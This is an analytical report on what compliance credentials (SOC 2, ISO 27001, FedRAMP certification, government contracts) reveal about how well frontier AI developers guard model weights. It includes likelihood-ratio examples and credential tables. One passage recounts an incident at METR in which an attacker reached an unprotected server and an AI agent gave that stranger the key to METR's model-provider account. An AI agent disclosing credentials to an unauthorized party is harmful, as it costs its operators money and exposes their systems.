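# Compliance certifications and government authorizations as evidence of security at AI developers

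## What the credentials are and how to read them as evidence

Compliance credentials are formal signs that an outside party has examined some part of a company's security, or has trusted the company enough to buy from it. They include auditors' reports, certificates of compliance with international standards, government approvals of cloud services, and government contracts. Software vendors and cloud companies routinely collect them, as do frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. Outsiders often treat the credentials as evidence of how well these developers protect their models.

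AI developers most need to guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report led by Sella Nevo for RAND, a US research organization, explains why copying them is attractive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). RAND also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

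Outsiders therefore want to know which attackers a developer can stop from stealing its model weights. A company that easily keeps out a hobbyist may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service. Asking the company doesn't settle the matter, because RAND accepts that developers hold much security information they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". A full account of the defenses would also help attackers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025) sketches three regimes that would test AI developers in particular, but as illustrations for policymakers, not descriptions of anything in force. So outsiders have to rely on credentials that accountants, standards bodies and procurement officials designed for other purposes.

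### Four kinds of credential

People tend to lump these credentials together as "certifications". They differ in who issues them, who pays, and what the issuer actually vouches for.

An attestation is an accountant's or assessor's signed opinion on a company's statements about its own controls. The usual example is the SOC 2 report, which comes from one of several examinations that certified public accountants offer and that the AICPA, their professional body, describes in *System and Organization Controls*. The company hires and pays the accountant. Its managers describe a system and declare that the controls around it met the company's own service commitments, judged against the profession's criteria, and the accountant gives an opinion on that declaration. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the examination generally covers the system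 or systems that provide a service to customers, and only readers who already know something about the system may use the report. The public usually learns little more than that a report exists. A SOC for Cybersecurity report, which accountants also offer, would be more useful to an outsider because it normally covers a whole organization's security program and is suitable for general readers.

ISO publishes ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, but ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* explains that it neither certifies companies nor accredits those that do. Separate certification bodies issue the certificates, and a national accreditation body may check the certifier, which ISO's *How to become a certification body* says adds another level of confidence. The company seeking the certificate is the certifier's "client", as Grant Thornton's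 *ISO certification services* puts it. The certifier confirms that the company's management system, its organized way of finding and treating security risks, conforms to the standard's specification, according to O'Reilly's *Certification Process*, a chapter from a pocket guide to the standard. A certifier can honestly confirm this without having any view on whether a particular attack would fail. Outsiders can look up accredited certificates in a public database.

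Most of the confusion concerns government authorization. The main American program is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which reviews cloud services for use by federal agencies. Its governing law, quoted in FedRAMP's definitions, limits it to services that process unclassified information. Independent assessors examine the services. Cloud providers have traditionally contracted with these assessors directly, so the program had no view of the prices, according to FedRAMP's *RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs*. FedRAMP then confirms that the service has completed a standard assessment and that agencies have enough information to make their own decisions. It does not accept risk on the government's behalf. An agency that wants to use the service must still grant its own authorization to operate (ATO), in which one of its officials accepts the risk of using the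 system.

The two decisions sound alike, and people in government confuse them. In a proposal to change the labels, FedRAMP reported that cloud providers often mistook its authorization for a government-wide ATO, and that federal employees often believed they could use any authorized service without their agency's oversight. Some agency security officials adopted services without reading the assessment materials, wrongly believing that someone else was overseeing them. The program's 2026 rules therefore use the term "FedRAMP certification", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. The statute, as published by GovInfo, still uses "authorization" but defines it as a certification that a service has completed the process.

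The rules also replaced the old Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D, and added an entry class, A. According to the guidance for agencies on FedRAMP's website, the classes describe the "amount and frequency of assurance information". So a Class D service has disclosed far more, and reports far more often, than a Class B service. The classes are naturally read as security levels, and Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes them as representing "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service". FedRAMP rejected that reading in a preview of the rules, which states that certification "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is". A Class D service is probably more secure on average, but that is an inference FedRAMP does not vouch for.

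With a contract award, the issuer pays the developer rather than the reverse. The issuer is a government agency, and it commits itself to a purchase. The contract may contain demanding security terms, or hardly any that cover the model weights. An award is some evidence of security, because an agency with secrets to lose has good reason to scrutinize a supplier before buying. But outsiders can't tell from the announcement of a purchase whether anyone inspected the cluster where the developer trains its next model.

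For the attestation, the certificate and the FedRAMP assessment, the company being examined pays the examiner. An examiner who fails too many clients will lose business. Accreditation, professional rules and the examiner's reputation encourage strictness, and payment alone does not show which influence is stronger. But the payment is a reason to ask how often companies fail, and to be careful with a credential when nobody knows.

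### Which thieves

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. Much of the discussion of AI security now uses terms from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The definitions in the table follow that report's text as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

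| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most such efforts |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
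| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state resources | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

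The attackers' budgets grow by a factor of ten or a hundred at each level, but RAND's confidence in the defense falls at the top. It says SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations at the corresponding attacker level, while SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most at its own. Even at SL4, stopping "most" attempts may not be enough, because RAND estimates that the leading countries can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a country that badly wants one developer's weights can try more than once.

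Readers can use this scale to ask two questions about a developer. The first is about ordinary enterprise security, meaning baseline controls such as access management, logging, patching, encryption and incident response. This corresponds roughly to SL2, which RAND describes as industry fundamentals and best practices carried out comprehensively. The second is about security against state attackers, meaning a government's own hackers or spies or the people working for them, and it starts at SL4. Insiders don't fit neatly under either question. RAND leaves them out of the SL2 threat model but calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A disgruntled employee acting alone belongs in OC3, but an employee recruited or blackmailed by a foreign service is part of a state operation.

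RAND presents its lists of measures for each security level as benchmarks to inform security teams, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It did not intend auditors to certify developers at a level such as SL3, so an outsider has to guess a developer's level from the credentials that do exist.

### Weighing a credential

What an issuer vouches for and what a credential makes probable are separate matters. An accountant who signs a SOC 2 report offers no opinion on foreign spies, yet the report could still be evidence about them if companies that resist spies held such reports much more often than companies that don't. The tool for measuring this is the likelihood ratio: the share of secure developers that hold the credential, divided by the share of insecure developers that hold it. To use it, start with the odds that the developer is secure before considering the credential,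 and multiply:

**odds after seeing the credential = odds before × likelihood ratio**

A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate where it was, and the further the ratio lies from 1, the more the estimate moves.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that out of 100 developers, 20 are strong on ordinary enterprise security and 80 are weak, so the starting estimate that any one of them is strong is 20%. Suppose also that 95% of the strong developers and 90% of the weak ones hold a SOC 2 report, which gives a likelihood ratio of 95/90, or about 1.06. Then 19 strong and 72 weak developers hold the report, and a developer with the report has a 19 in 91 chance of being strong, or about 21%, which is about one percentage point above the starting estimate.

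One strong developer and eight weak ones lack the report, so a developer without it has a 1 in 9 chance of being strong, or about 11%. Learning that the report is missing nearly halves the estimated chance that a developer is strong.

If 60% of strong developers and 30% of weak ones hold a scarcer credential, a ratio of 2, the holders among 100 developers are 12 strong and 24 weak. The estimated chance that a holder is strong then rises from 20% to about 33%.

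A credential that almost every developer holds does little to distinguish between them, however much work it took to earn. There is reason to expect many credentials to become this common, because a voluntary scheme has to set requirements that companies are willing to meet. Mitch and colleagues rated the security that each of their hypothetical regimes would achieve as high for mandatory government standards, medium for an authorization that developers seek so they can sell to federal agencies, and medium-low for certification by an industry body, because strict requirements would deter the firms that a voluntary scheme needs.

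When nearly every competent company has a credential, lacking it can change an estimate more than holding it does, as the SOC 2 numbers show. But a company may lack a credential for reasons other than weak security. A young company may not have reached its first audit, and one that sells nothing to the government has little use for FedRAMP. The more strong developers lack a credential for such reasons, the weaker the evidence from its absence. Lacking the scarcer credential in the example lowers the estimate only from 20% to 12.5%, a smaller change than the rise from holding it.

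Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several credentials overstates the evidence if, among equally secure developers, holding one credential makes holding another more likely. Suppose the starting odds that a developer is strong are 1 to 4, and it holds two credentials, each with a ratio of 2. Multiplying the odds by both ratios gives even odds, or a 50% chance that the developer is strong. But if the second issuer relies on the first issuer's audit, the second credential adds almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near 33%, the figure for the first credential alone.

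FedRAMP (2026) lets a provider seek Class A certification based on a SOC 2 Type II report (which covers tests of controls over a period of time) completed within the past 12 months. Class A also requires more, including information on seven security indicators such as passwordless login and restricted network traffic, and FedRAMP warns applicants that writing "see SOC 2 report" is not enough. Still, a company that advertises both credentials may have gone through one main audit, so a reader who treats them as independent would count much of the same evidence twice. Separate audits also overlap as evidence, though less, because a company with a skilled compliance department will tend to pass all of them.

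The ratio also depends on which question the reader is asking. Suppose the invented population for the scarcer credential is scaled up to 1,000 developers, of which 200 are strong on enterprise security and 360 hold the credential. Suppose also that 20 of the 200 can stop a standard state operation, and that 60% of those 20 hold the credential, like other strong developers. Then 12 of the 360 holders can stop a state, or 3.3%, against a starting estimate of 2%. The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.7 because the developers that would lose to a state now include 180 with strong enterprise security, which hold the credential as often as the state-resistant ones do. The starting estimate changes more, from 20% to 2%, so even after the credential raises it by two-thirds, the developer is still very likely to lose.

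A credential could have a high ratio for state resistance if only state-resistant companies met its requirements. Existing credentials overlap only slightly with such requirements. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes compliance with FedRAMP's High standards, but as one of roughly forty measures that SL4 adds to those of the three lower levels. A developer that claims SL4 without meeting those standards needs to explain why, while one that meets them has satisfied only one of those measures. For SL5, the starting estimate matters more than any ratio. RAND judged in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", and an analyst who thinks that still holds should start at or near zero, where even a very good credential would change the estimate little.

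## SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Most frontier developers advertise a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both, usually as a badge on a web page. The underlying documents describe which systems the auditor examined, which controls the company claims to run and, in some SOC 2 reports, which of those controls failed. Developers seldom publish these reports, but some smaller organizations do, including METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and sometimes handles unreleased ones. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows in detail how an examination is carried out.

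### How a SOC 2 examination works

A company's managers start by describing a system, and the auditor examines only what falls within the boundary they set. METR's managers described its evaluation platform, including the servers, data stores, software, staff roles and procedures. They included deployment pipelines, password and key management, and alerting, but excluded developer sandboxes and non-production accounts.

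Managers then choose among the five categories of the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. METR chose security alone, while the latest report on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* also covers availability, confidentiality and privacy. Under the professional rules quoted in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020), criteria from an AICPA-designated body are suitable by definition, so an accountant doesn't have to argue that the Trust Services Criteria suit a company with model weights to protect.

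The SOC 2 criteria are broad, and managers write their own controls to meet them. The AICPA gives examples, called points of focus, for each criterion. A company's controls need not address every one, according to *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a guide from the accounting firm Baker Tilly. The company and its auditor decide together whether the controls materially meet the criteria, so controls can differ widely between companies. For example, METR reviews its users' access every quarter, while QuesTek (2026), a materials-software company whose SOC 2 report is also public, does so once a year.

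A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, in METR's case August 1, 2025. METR's auditor concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet the organization's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", a condition that a Type 1 auditor does not test.

A Type 2 auditor tests whether controls worked over a period. QuesTek's report covers the year to February 28, 2026, and its auditors questioned staff, observed controls in use, inspected documents and sometimes performed a control again. For many controls they checked only a sample, such as some of the new employees. The period can also be much shorter than a year. Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024), from another software company, covers three months. The AICPA's notice inside it lets the company display the SOC logo for twelve months after the report's date, so the logo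 can still be on display more than a year after the tests finished.

When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception. QuesTek's controls required the company to track serious software flaws to resolution. In a sample of its quarterly fixes, the auditors found that it had missed its own deadline for 917 of 932 high-severity flaws and 45 of 46 critical ones. This is a bad result for a baseline control, and a compliance badge would not show it.

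The auditor then decides whether the exceptions are serious enough to change the overall opinion. If other controls make up for the failure, the opinion can stay unqualified, or "clean". If a criterion goes unmet, the auditor normally issues a qualified opinion, which approves the controls except for a specified problem. If the failures are pervasive, the auditor normally issues an adverse opinion instead. A company with a qualified opinion can still truthfully advertise that it has completed a SOC 2 examination, so a customer who obtains the report should read the opinion and the exceptions first.

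Exception counts don't give a fair comparison between companies, because each exception is measured against the company's own promises. METR promises to apply critical patches within three days and other patches within seven. A company that allows itself ninety days could patch far more slowly and have fewer exceptions.

A SOC 2 report may also leave out a company's suppliers. METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and its auditor used the carve-out method, which meant excluding AWS's services from the examination and assuming that AWS guards its data centers and destroys old hardware properly. METR's managers read AWS's own SOC 2 report each year to check this. Under the alternative, the inclusive method, the auditor examines the supplier's controls too, but a large cloud company has little reason to let every customer's auditor do so. Frontier developers face the same issue.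 According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, outside cloud providers host the infrastructure for its products, so finding out who can physically reach the machines that hold the weights probably requires the providers' reports as well as OpenAI's.

### Privileged access, from criterion to evidence

Privileged access lets administrators change systems, read stored data and grant access to other people. Little else would be as useful to someone trying to steal model weights, so privileged access is a good test of what an audit can establish.

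The relevant criterion, CC6.3, requires a company to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles, and to consider least privilege (nobody gets more access than the job needs) and segregation of duties. METR lists several relevant controls. Only authorized staff may administer its databases, operating systems and encryption keys. Staff review access every quarter and track any necessary changes until they are made. When someone leaves, a checklist prompts the operations team to close the person's accounts within three days.

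METR's auditor assessed only the design of these controls. In a Type 2 examination of the same controls, an auditor would typically pick one or two of the year's four access reviews and ask for the list of accounts, the reviewer's sign-off and the tickets for any access the reviewer decided to remove. The auditor would also sample the personnel department's list of leavers and compare each departure date with the date the account closed. An account still open a week after the departure would be an exception. In a simpler set of tests, QuesTek's auditors inspected the documents from its annual review, looked at the role settings in AWS, GitHub and several other systems, and noted no exceptions.

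This is real evidence, but it misses a lot. A manager who approves two hundred accounts in five minutes leaves much the same sign-off as one who questions each of them. If an administrator who needs access to the weights for work copies them, or a spy does so with the administrator's stolen login, the account has still followed every rule about who may hold access. The auditor also doesn't try to break in. QuesTek's auditors read the report of an outside firm's annual penetration test, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and confirmed that managers had followed up the important findings.

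The auditor also doesn't see what staff do outside the boundary. METR (2026) described an incident in March 2026, three months after its auditor had signed the report. A researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an application written largely by AI. A flaw in the application silently switched off the login requirement. An attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a model provider, and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the provider had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its ordinary work also uses a great deal of computing.

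The incident is evidence both for and against the value of a SOC 2 report. The theft happened on a machine that no auditor of METR's platform would have examined. But the researcher had no access to sensitive data, and METR found no sign that the attacker had reached any, so access limits like those described in the SOC 2 report probably kept the damage small.

In May 2026 METR also discovered that a bug in its public transcript viewer exposed a database where staff had accidentally put some sensitive model outputs. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no evidence that attackers had exploited it. An opinion about the design of controls in August 2025 could hardly have ruled out such a mistake the following spring.

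### How ISO 27001 certification works

A company seeking an ISO 27001 certificate first decides which parts of its business its management system will cover. It then carries out a risk assessment, in which staff identify what could go wrong with the information in scope, estimate how likely and harmful each event would be, and decide whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept each risk.

The company selects controls for the risks it wants to reduce and compares them with Annex A, a list at the back of ISO 27001. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls: 37 organizational, 8 people, 14 physical and 34 technological. One of the technological controls requires the company to restrict and manage privileged access rights. The company records its choices in a Statement of Applicability, which gives a reason for including or excluding each control and notes whether it is in place.

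Much therefore depends on the risk assessment. A developer that listed the risk "a foreign intelligence service copies our weights" and then accepted it because it judged prevention too expensive could in principle conform to the standard. A competent certifier would ask who had approved that decision and whether it followed the company's own method, but would not substitute its own judgment of how much protection the weights deserve.

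Certification takes two audits. At stage 1 the certifier reads the company's documents and checks that it is ready for stage 2. At stage 2 the auditors interview staff and sample records to find out whether people follow the system. For privileged access, they might ask for the record of a recent review, much as a SOC 2 auditor would. A major nonconformity (a failure to meet the standard) blocks the certificate until the company corrects it, while a minor one usually requires only a plan to correct it. Surveillance audits, each covering part of the system, normally follow once a year, and a full recertification comes after three years.

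A certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2024) issued to Google is typical. The previous cycle ended in May 2021 and the certificate's expiry date was May 14, 2024, with surveillance audits in between. The certificate refers to a Statement of Applicability dated August 11, 2023. It applies only to the assets, services and locations listed in a scoping section at the back, which is the most important part for an outsider. On a later certificate for Google, EY CertifyPoint (2026) added a warning about the "inherent limitations" of certification based on samples.

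Companies publish ISO certificates more readily than SOC 2 reports, but a certificate contains far less information. It doesn't include test results or exceptions, so if QuesTek's patching record had come up in an ISO audit, the certificate would not have shown it. The Statement of Applicability is more informative, and OpenAI lists its own among the documents on its portal. But even a full statement shows only which controls the company chose, not how well they work.

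### What the developers hold

Developers' websites vary widely in how much detail they give about credentials. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) marks which audits cover each of eight enterprise products. Anthropic names the credentials for its commercial products but gives no dates. Google Cloud publishes a long list of services and the audits that apply to each. xAI's *Security* directs customers who have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to a private page, and Mistral's *Do you have SOC2 or ISO27001 certification?* gives a one-sentence answer. Meta describes audits of a service for managing virtual-reality headsets, but it stopped selling that service in February 2026.

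| Developer | Credentials | Scope given | Date given | Who can read the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 | API, Codex and business versions of ChatGPT | SOC 2 period: July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026 | SOC 2: customers with a portal account; ISO certificate: public |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Types 1 and 2, ISO 27001 | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | None | On request |
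| Google Cloud | SOC 1, 2 and 3, ISO 27001 | Named cloud services, including generative AI on Vertex AI | Service lists of May 11 and July 16, 2026 | ISO certificate: public; SOC 3: a summary for general readers |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type 2 | None | Page updated May 9, 2026 | Under NDA |
| Mistral | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 | None | None | On request |
| Meta | SOC 2 and 3, ISO 27001 | Horizon managed services (headsets) | None | SOC 2: customers, or others under NDA |

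Every developer in the table except Meta advertises a SOC 2 report for its AI services or for the company in general, so a reader can infer almost nothing from the report's existence about which of them is more secure. The differences that would matter, such as those in exceptions, audit periods and boundaries, are mostly in documents that only customers can read.

Meta's row shows why scope matters. Someone could truthfully call Meta "ISO 27001 certified" because of an audit of headset management. For the company's AI service, Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* promise encryption, vulnerability testing and a security management system, but mention neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO certificate. Manus' *Security you can build on* advertises both for Manus, an AI agent company that described itself in March 2026 as part of Meta. But an audit of Manus would be weak evidence about the clusters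 where Meta trains its own models. Meta's missing credentials are also weak evidence of poor security, because Meta has built its business on consumers and advertisers, who rarely ask for a SOC 2 report.

For the other developers, the scope covers products that customers buy. An audit of these products can provide evidence about the security of released models' weights, since a developer has to load the weights onto the machines that answer customers' requests. OpenAI's auditors evaluated the infrastructure behind the API and several versions of ChatGPT, so they probably examined some systems that hold weights. But OpenAI's list of eight products doesn't include a research network or a training cluster, where unreleased models are kept. Some controls, such as background checks and staff laptop management, presumably apply across a whole company, so a good result for those is some evidence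 about the security of research work as well.

Even inside the boundary, the auditor judges controls against the company's commitments to its customers. METR's published commitments cover areas such as unauthorized access, intrusion detection and encryption of customer data. An AI developer's customers want their own prompts and files kept private but have no particular claim on the weights. A developer could meet every commitment to its customers without promising them anything about weight theft.

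Some of the more accessible documents are also the least independent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* include a questionnaire, listed since January 2026, in which a company answers yes-or-no questions about its own security controls. Anthropic offers customers an outside attestation letter on a US standard for sensitive unclassified data, but again under NDA.

Several developers also display a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems in which security is one of several concerns, alongside others such as bias, fairness and transparency (Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*). Holders such as Anthropic have shown an auditor that they govern their AI in an organized way, but this is not much evidence about whether someone could copy their model weights.

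### How much an audit is worth

The case for these audits is that they produce dated evidence from outside the company on matters customers could otherwise only ask about. OpenAI's two latest SOC 2 reports cover January 2025 to June 2026 without a gap. A company that had never reviewed access or kept logs would struggle to produce eighteen months of records for a careful auditor. Incident handling also leaves records, and QuesTek's auditors inspected every security incident ticket from the year, not a sample. According to METR's description of its system, its logs record usernames, network addresses and times, which investigators need to reconstruct an intrusion.

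QuesTek's exceptions count in favor of the audits, because they show that paid auditors can deliver unwelcome results, at least in the body of a report. The auditor, whom QuesTek was paying, recorded that the company had missed its deadline for 98% of serious flaws.

Still, the client influences nearly everything that determines the result. It sets the scope, writes the controls, sets the deadlines and hires the auditor, whom it can replace the next year. A strict auditor and a lax one can both issue a clean opinion, and most buyers only check that a report exists, so the lax auditor has an advantage on price and speed. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* quotes Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, warning that some firms rely too heavily on outside software platforms "without applying the professional judgment required by our standards". The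 AICPA has told the peer reviewers who check accounting firms' work to look more closely at SOC 2 examinations, including those by high-volume firms.

These platforms collect evidence from a company's systems and organize it for the auditor. METR uses Vanta, and QuesTek uses Drata. The platforms save a lot of tedious work, and their automatic records can be more complete than screenshots gathered once a year. The danger is that the platform ends up doing the auditor's job.

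In March 2026, an anonymous post titled *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) alleged that the compliance start-up Delve had produced fake evidence, generated auditors' conclusions for audit firms that "rubber stamp reports", and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they had fully complied. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, reported that the accusations concern both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, and warned that companies which relied on flawed certifications might themselves be liable. Delve disputes the claims and, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, attributed the similarities between its clients' reports to standard industry templates.

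The reply is somewhat persuasive about the wording, because METR's and QuesTek's reports, prepared with other platforms, also share whole sentences of boilerplate. But templates would not explain the serious allegations, still unproven, that evidence was fabricated and conclusions were written before any testing. The clients that Inc. named as leaving Delve (Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x) are start-ups selling AI applications, not frontier developers, so the affair is not direct evidence against any developer in the table.

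Lax auditors make an unread report from an unknown auditor weaker evidence of security. In the previous section's hypothetical example, 60% of strong developers and 30% of weak ones held a credential, so holding it raised the estimated chance that a developer was strong from 20% to about 33%. If lax auditors supply the credential to another 15% of the weak developers, the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to about 1.3, and the estimate for a holder reaches only 25%. A customer who can read the report can partly correct for this by checking who signed it, whether the tests look specific to the company, and whether the auditor found anything wrong.

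Outright fabrication seems unlikely when a large developer has a year-long Type 2 report from an established auditor, and such a report is decent evidence that the baseline controls exist and that staff mostly operate them. It is much weaker evidence of protection against state attackers, who can recruit an authorized administrator or use a flaw that nobody else has found. A poor audit can also make a FedRAMP Class A application that relies on it look more credible than it should.

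## FedRAMP authorization and how its reviews work in practice

A FedRAMP review should be stronger evidence of security than a SOC 2 examination for two reasons. The government chooses the requirements, so a company can't improve its result by promising less. Government reviewers also read the results after the provider's paid assessor has finished, so they can catch a lax assessment. Both advantages have shrunk recently because FedRAMP gives providers more freedom in how they meet its requirements and has fewer people to check that they do.

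### The older route

FedRAMP calls its older route Rev5, after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each level of service, FedRAMP selected a baseline set of controls that the provider must meet. The High baseline contains more than 400 controls, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

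The provider first writes a security plan explaining how it meets each control. It then hires an independent assessor, which tests the controls and reports the results. A federal agency that wants the service sponsors it. The agency's officials review the plan and the assessor's report and, if satisfied, grant an authorization to operate. FedRAMP's staff then review the same documents and, if they find them adequate, list the service as authorized. Other agencies can then reuse the documents instead of starting again. Afterwards, the provider must keep sending its agency customers security information, such as vulnerability scan results.

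By late 2024 final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, according to FedRAMP (2025), and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. A developer might have lacked a Rev5 authorization simply because it had no sponsor or was unwilling to wait. Holding one was evidence of persistence and a sufficient budget as well as some degree of security.

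FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* describes providers' plans as "not particularly relevant" compared with what they did, and says that providers mostly used their lists of planned fixes to leave weaknesses unfixed for long periods. The program will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, but existing ones will remain active until at least the end of 2028.

### The 20x route

In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, announced a replacement called FedRAMP 20x. A provider on this route needs no sponsor, because FedRAMP certifies the service directly. The provider demonstrates outcomes instead of explaining its plans control by control. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists more than forty of these outcomes. One is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs.

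The provider should collect much of the evidence automatically. For that indicator, it might run an hourly script that lists everyone who can read a database and raises an alarm if anyone outside an approved group appears. In the first 20x pilot, FedRAMP required providers to submit a machine-readable assessment that marked each check as true, false or partial, along with an assessor's summary of how it examined the checks.

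An hourly check is better evidence than the one or two access reviews that a SOC 2 auditor might sample from a whole year. But the provider largely decides what to check. In its guidance on the indicators, FedRAMP says it is "intentionally vague" about the activities it expects because services differ so much, and in most cases it sets no numerical targets. As with SOC 2, this is a weakness because a company can choose a measure that is easy to meet.

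The pilot for Moderate services ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. Its results gave some support to both sides. FedRAMP (2026) reported that the approach freed security teams from "checkbox compliance" and that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools, but also that assessors were unsure how deeply and broadly they had to test.

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released in June, brought both routes into one rulebook. Class A, the entry class, accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, but once a company in that class has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher (FedRAMP, 2026). A weak SOC 2 audit can therefore help a company enter Class A, but the company can't rely on it indefinitely. FedRAMP opened 20x applications for Classes B and C on August 31, 2026, and plans to offer Class D in early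 2027.

FedRAMP's reporting rules are stricter than before. Providers must send quarterly reports covering known vulnerabilities they have accepted, major changes and incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that providers have 15 minutes to make an initial report of a serious incident in a Class D service. But FedRAMP also removed most of the specific values in the Rev5 baselines, such as how soon a provider must disable an unused account, and now expects providers to set their own. Two Rev5 services in the same class may therefore differ more than they used to.

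### OpenAI's certification and its rivals' status

On August 18, 2025, FedRAMP began prioritizing conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal workers. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) included single sign-on, separation of customers' data, and either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. Services also had to be able to meet FedRAMP 20x requirements within two months, but none of the criteria concerned protecting model weights.

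FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the priority list on September 2, according to FedRAMP's changelog, and OpenAI planned to complete a 20x Low authorization by early November. A government shutdown lasted until November 12, which may explain the delay. At the end of the year, GSA's *AI in action* (2025) still listed January 2026 as the expected completion date for the first three prioritized AI services. OpenAI's entry in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public database, shows it as certified since January 9.

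OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform had reached 20x Moderate, less than eight months after FedRAMP put ChatGPT on the list. OpenAI said the process "did not require choosing between speed and rigor". Much of the older route's delay came from queues and paperwork, and FedRAMP gave prioritized companies extra help, so the speed isn't good evidence of a lax review. But OpenAI obtained Moderate while assessors were still unsure how much testing the new process required. The Marketplace still labels OpenAI's certification "20x Pilot", and FedRAMP did not grant any company a full 20x Class C certification until the fall of 2026.

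The certified product is a separate version of OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* directs government customers to their own endpoint, the address where their software sends requests. This version has extra access restrictions and fewer features, and it searches stored pages instead of the live web. Ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise, which businesses buy, may not have all of the same restrictions.

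The table shows the FedRAMP status of four developers in 2026. The details for xAI come from FedScoop and a FedRAMP Marketplace entry that matches xAI's application. The details for Claude come from Anthropic.

| Developer | Service | Position under FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | Certified, 20x Pilot, Class C (formerly Moderate) |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | Not authorized as sold on Amazon's marketplace; agencies can use Claude at High through other services |
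| Google | Vertex AI | Offers a High environment, which also hosts Claude |
| xAI | Grok Enterprise for Government | Not certified; Rev5 application for Class D (formerly High) in process since April 10, 2026 |

xAI's application is a reminder that appearing in the Marketplace and being certified are different things. The Department of Agriculture is sponsoring it, and FedScoop cites an estimate from Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, that the process could take a couple of years. A pending application shows that xAI wants federal customers and has found one willing to vouch for it. It is hardly any evidence yet about how well xAI protects anything.

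### What the scope rule covers

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider's assessment to cover everything that is "likely to handle" federal customer data, along with anything else that is likely to affect whether the data stays confidential, accurate and available.

FedRAMP defines federal customer data as whatever an agency or its users "upload, store, or otherwise supply" to the service, excluding metadata such as account information. This includes an official's prompts and uploaded files but not model weights, which the developer supplies. "Handle" covers any action taken with the data. The resources a provider must consider include employees and policies as well as machines and code.

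The servers that answer agencies' requests are clearly inside the boundary, so a FedRAMP certification is some evidence about the security of released models, as is a SOC 2 audit of commercial products. Many of the controls on those servers protect both prompts and weights, since an intruder who can't log in can't copy either.

If a developer keeps master copies of its weights in a separate storage system from which its servers load them, it has a reason under the rule to protect that storage against tampering, but not against theft. Someone who replaced a master copy with a doctored one could make the service leak or corrupt an agency's files, whereas stealing a copy of the weights would not affect federal data.

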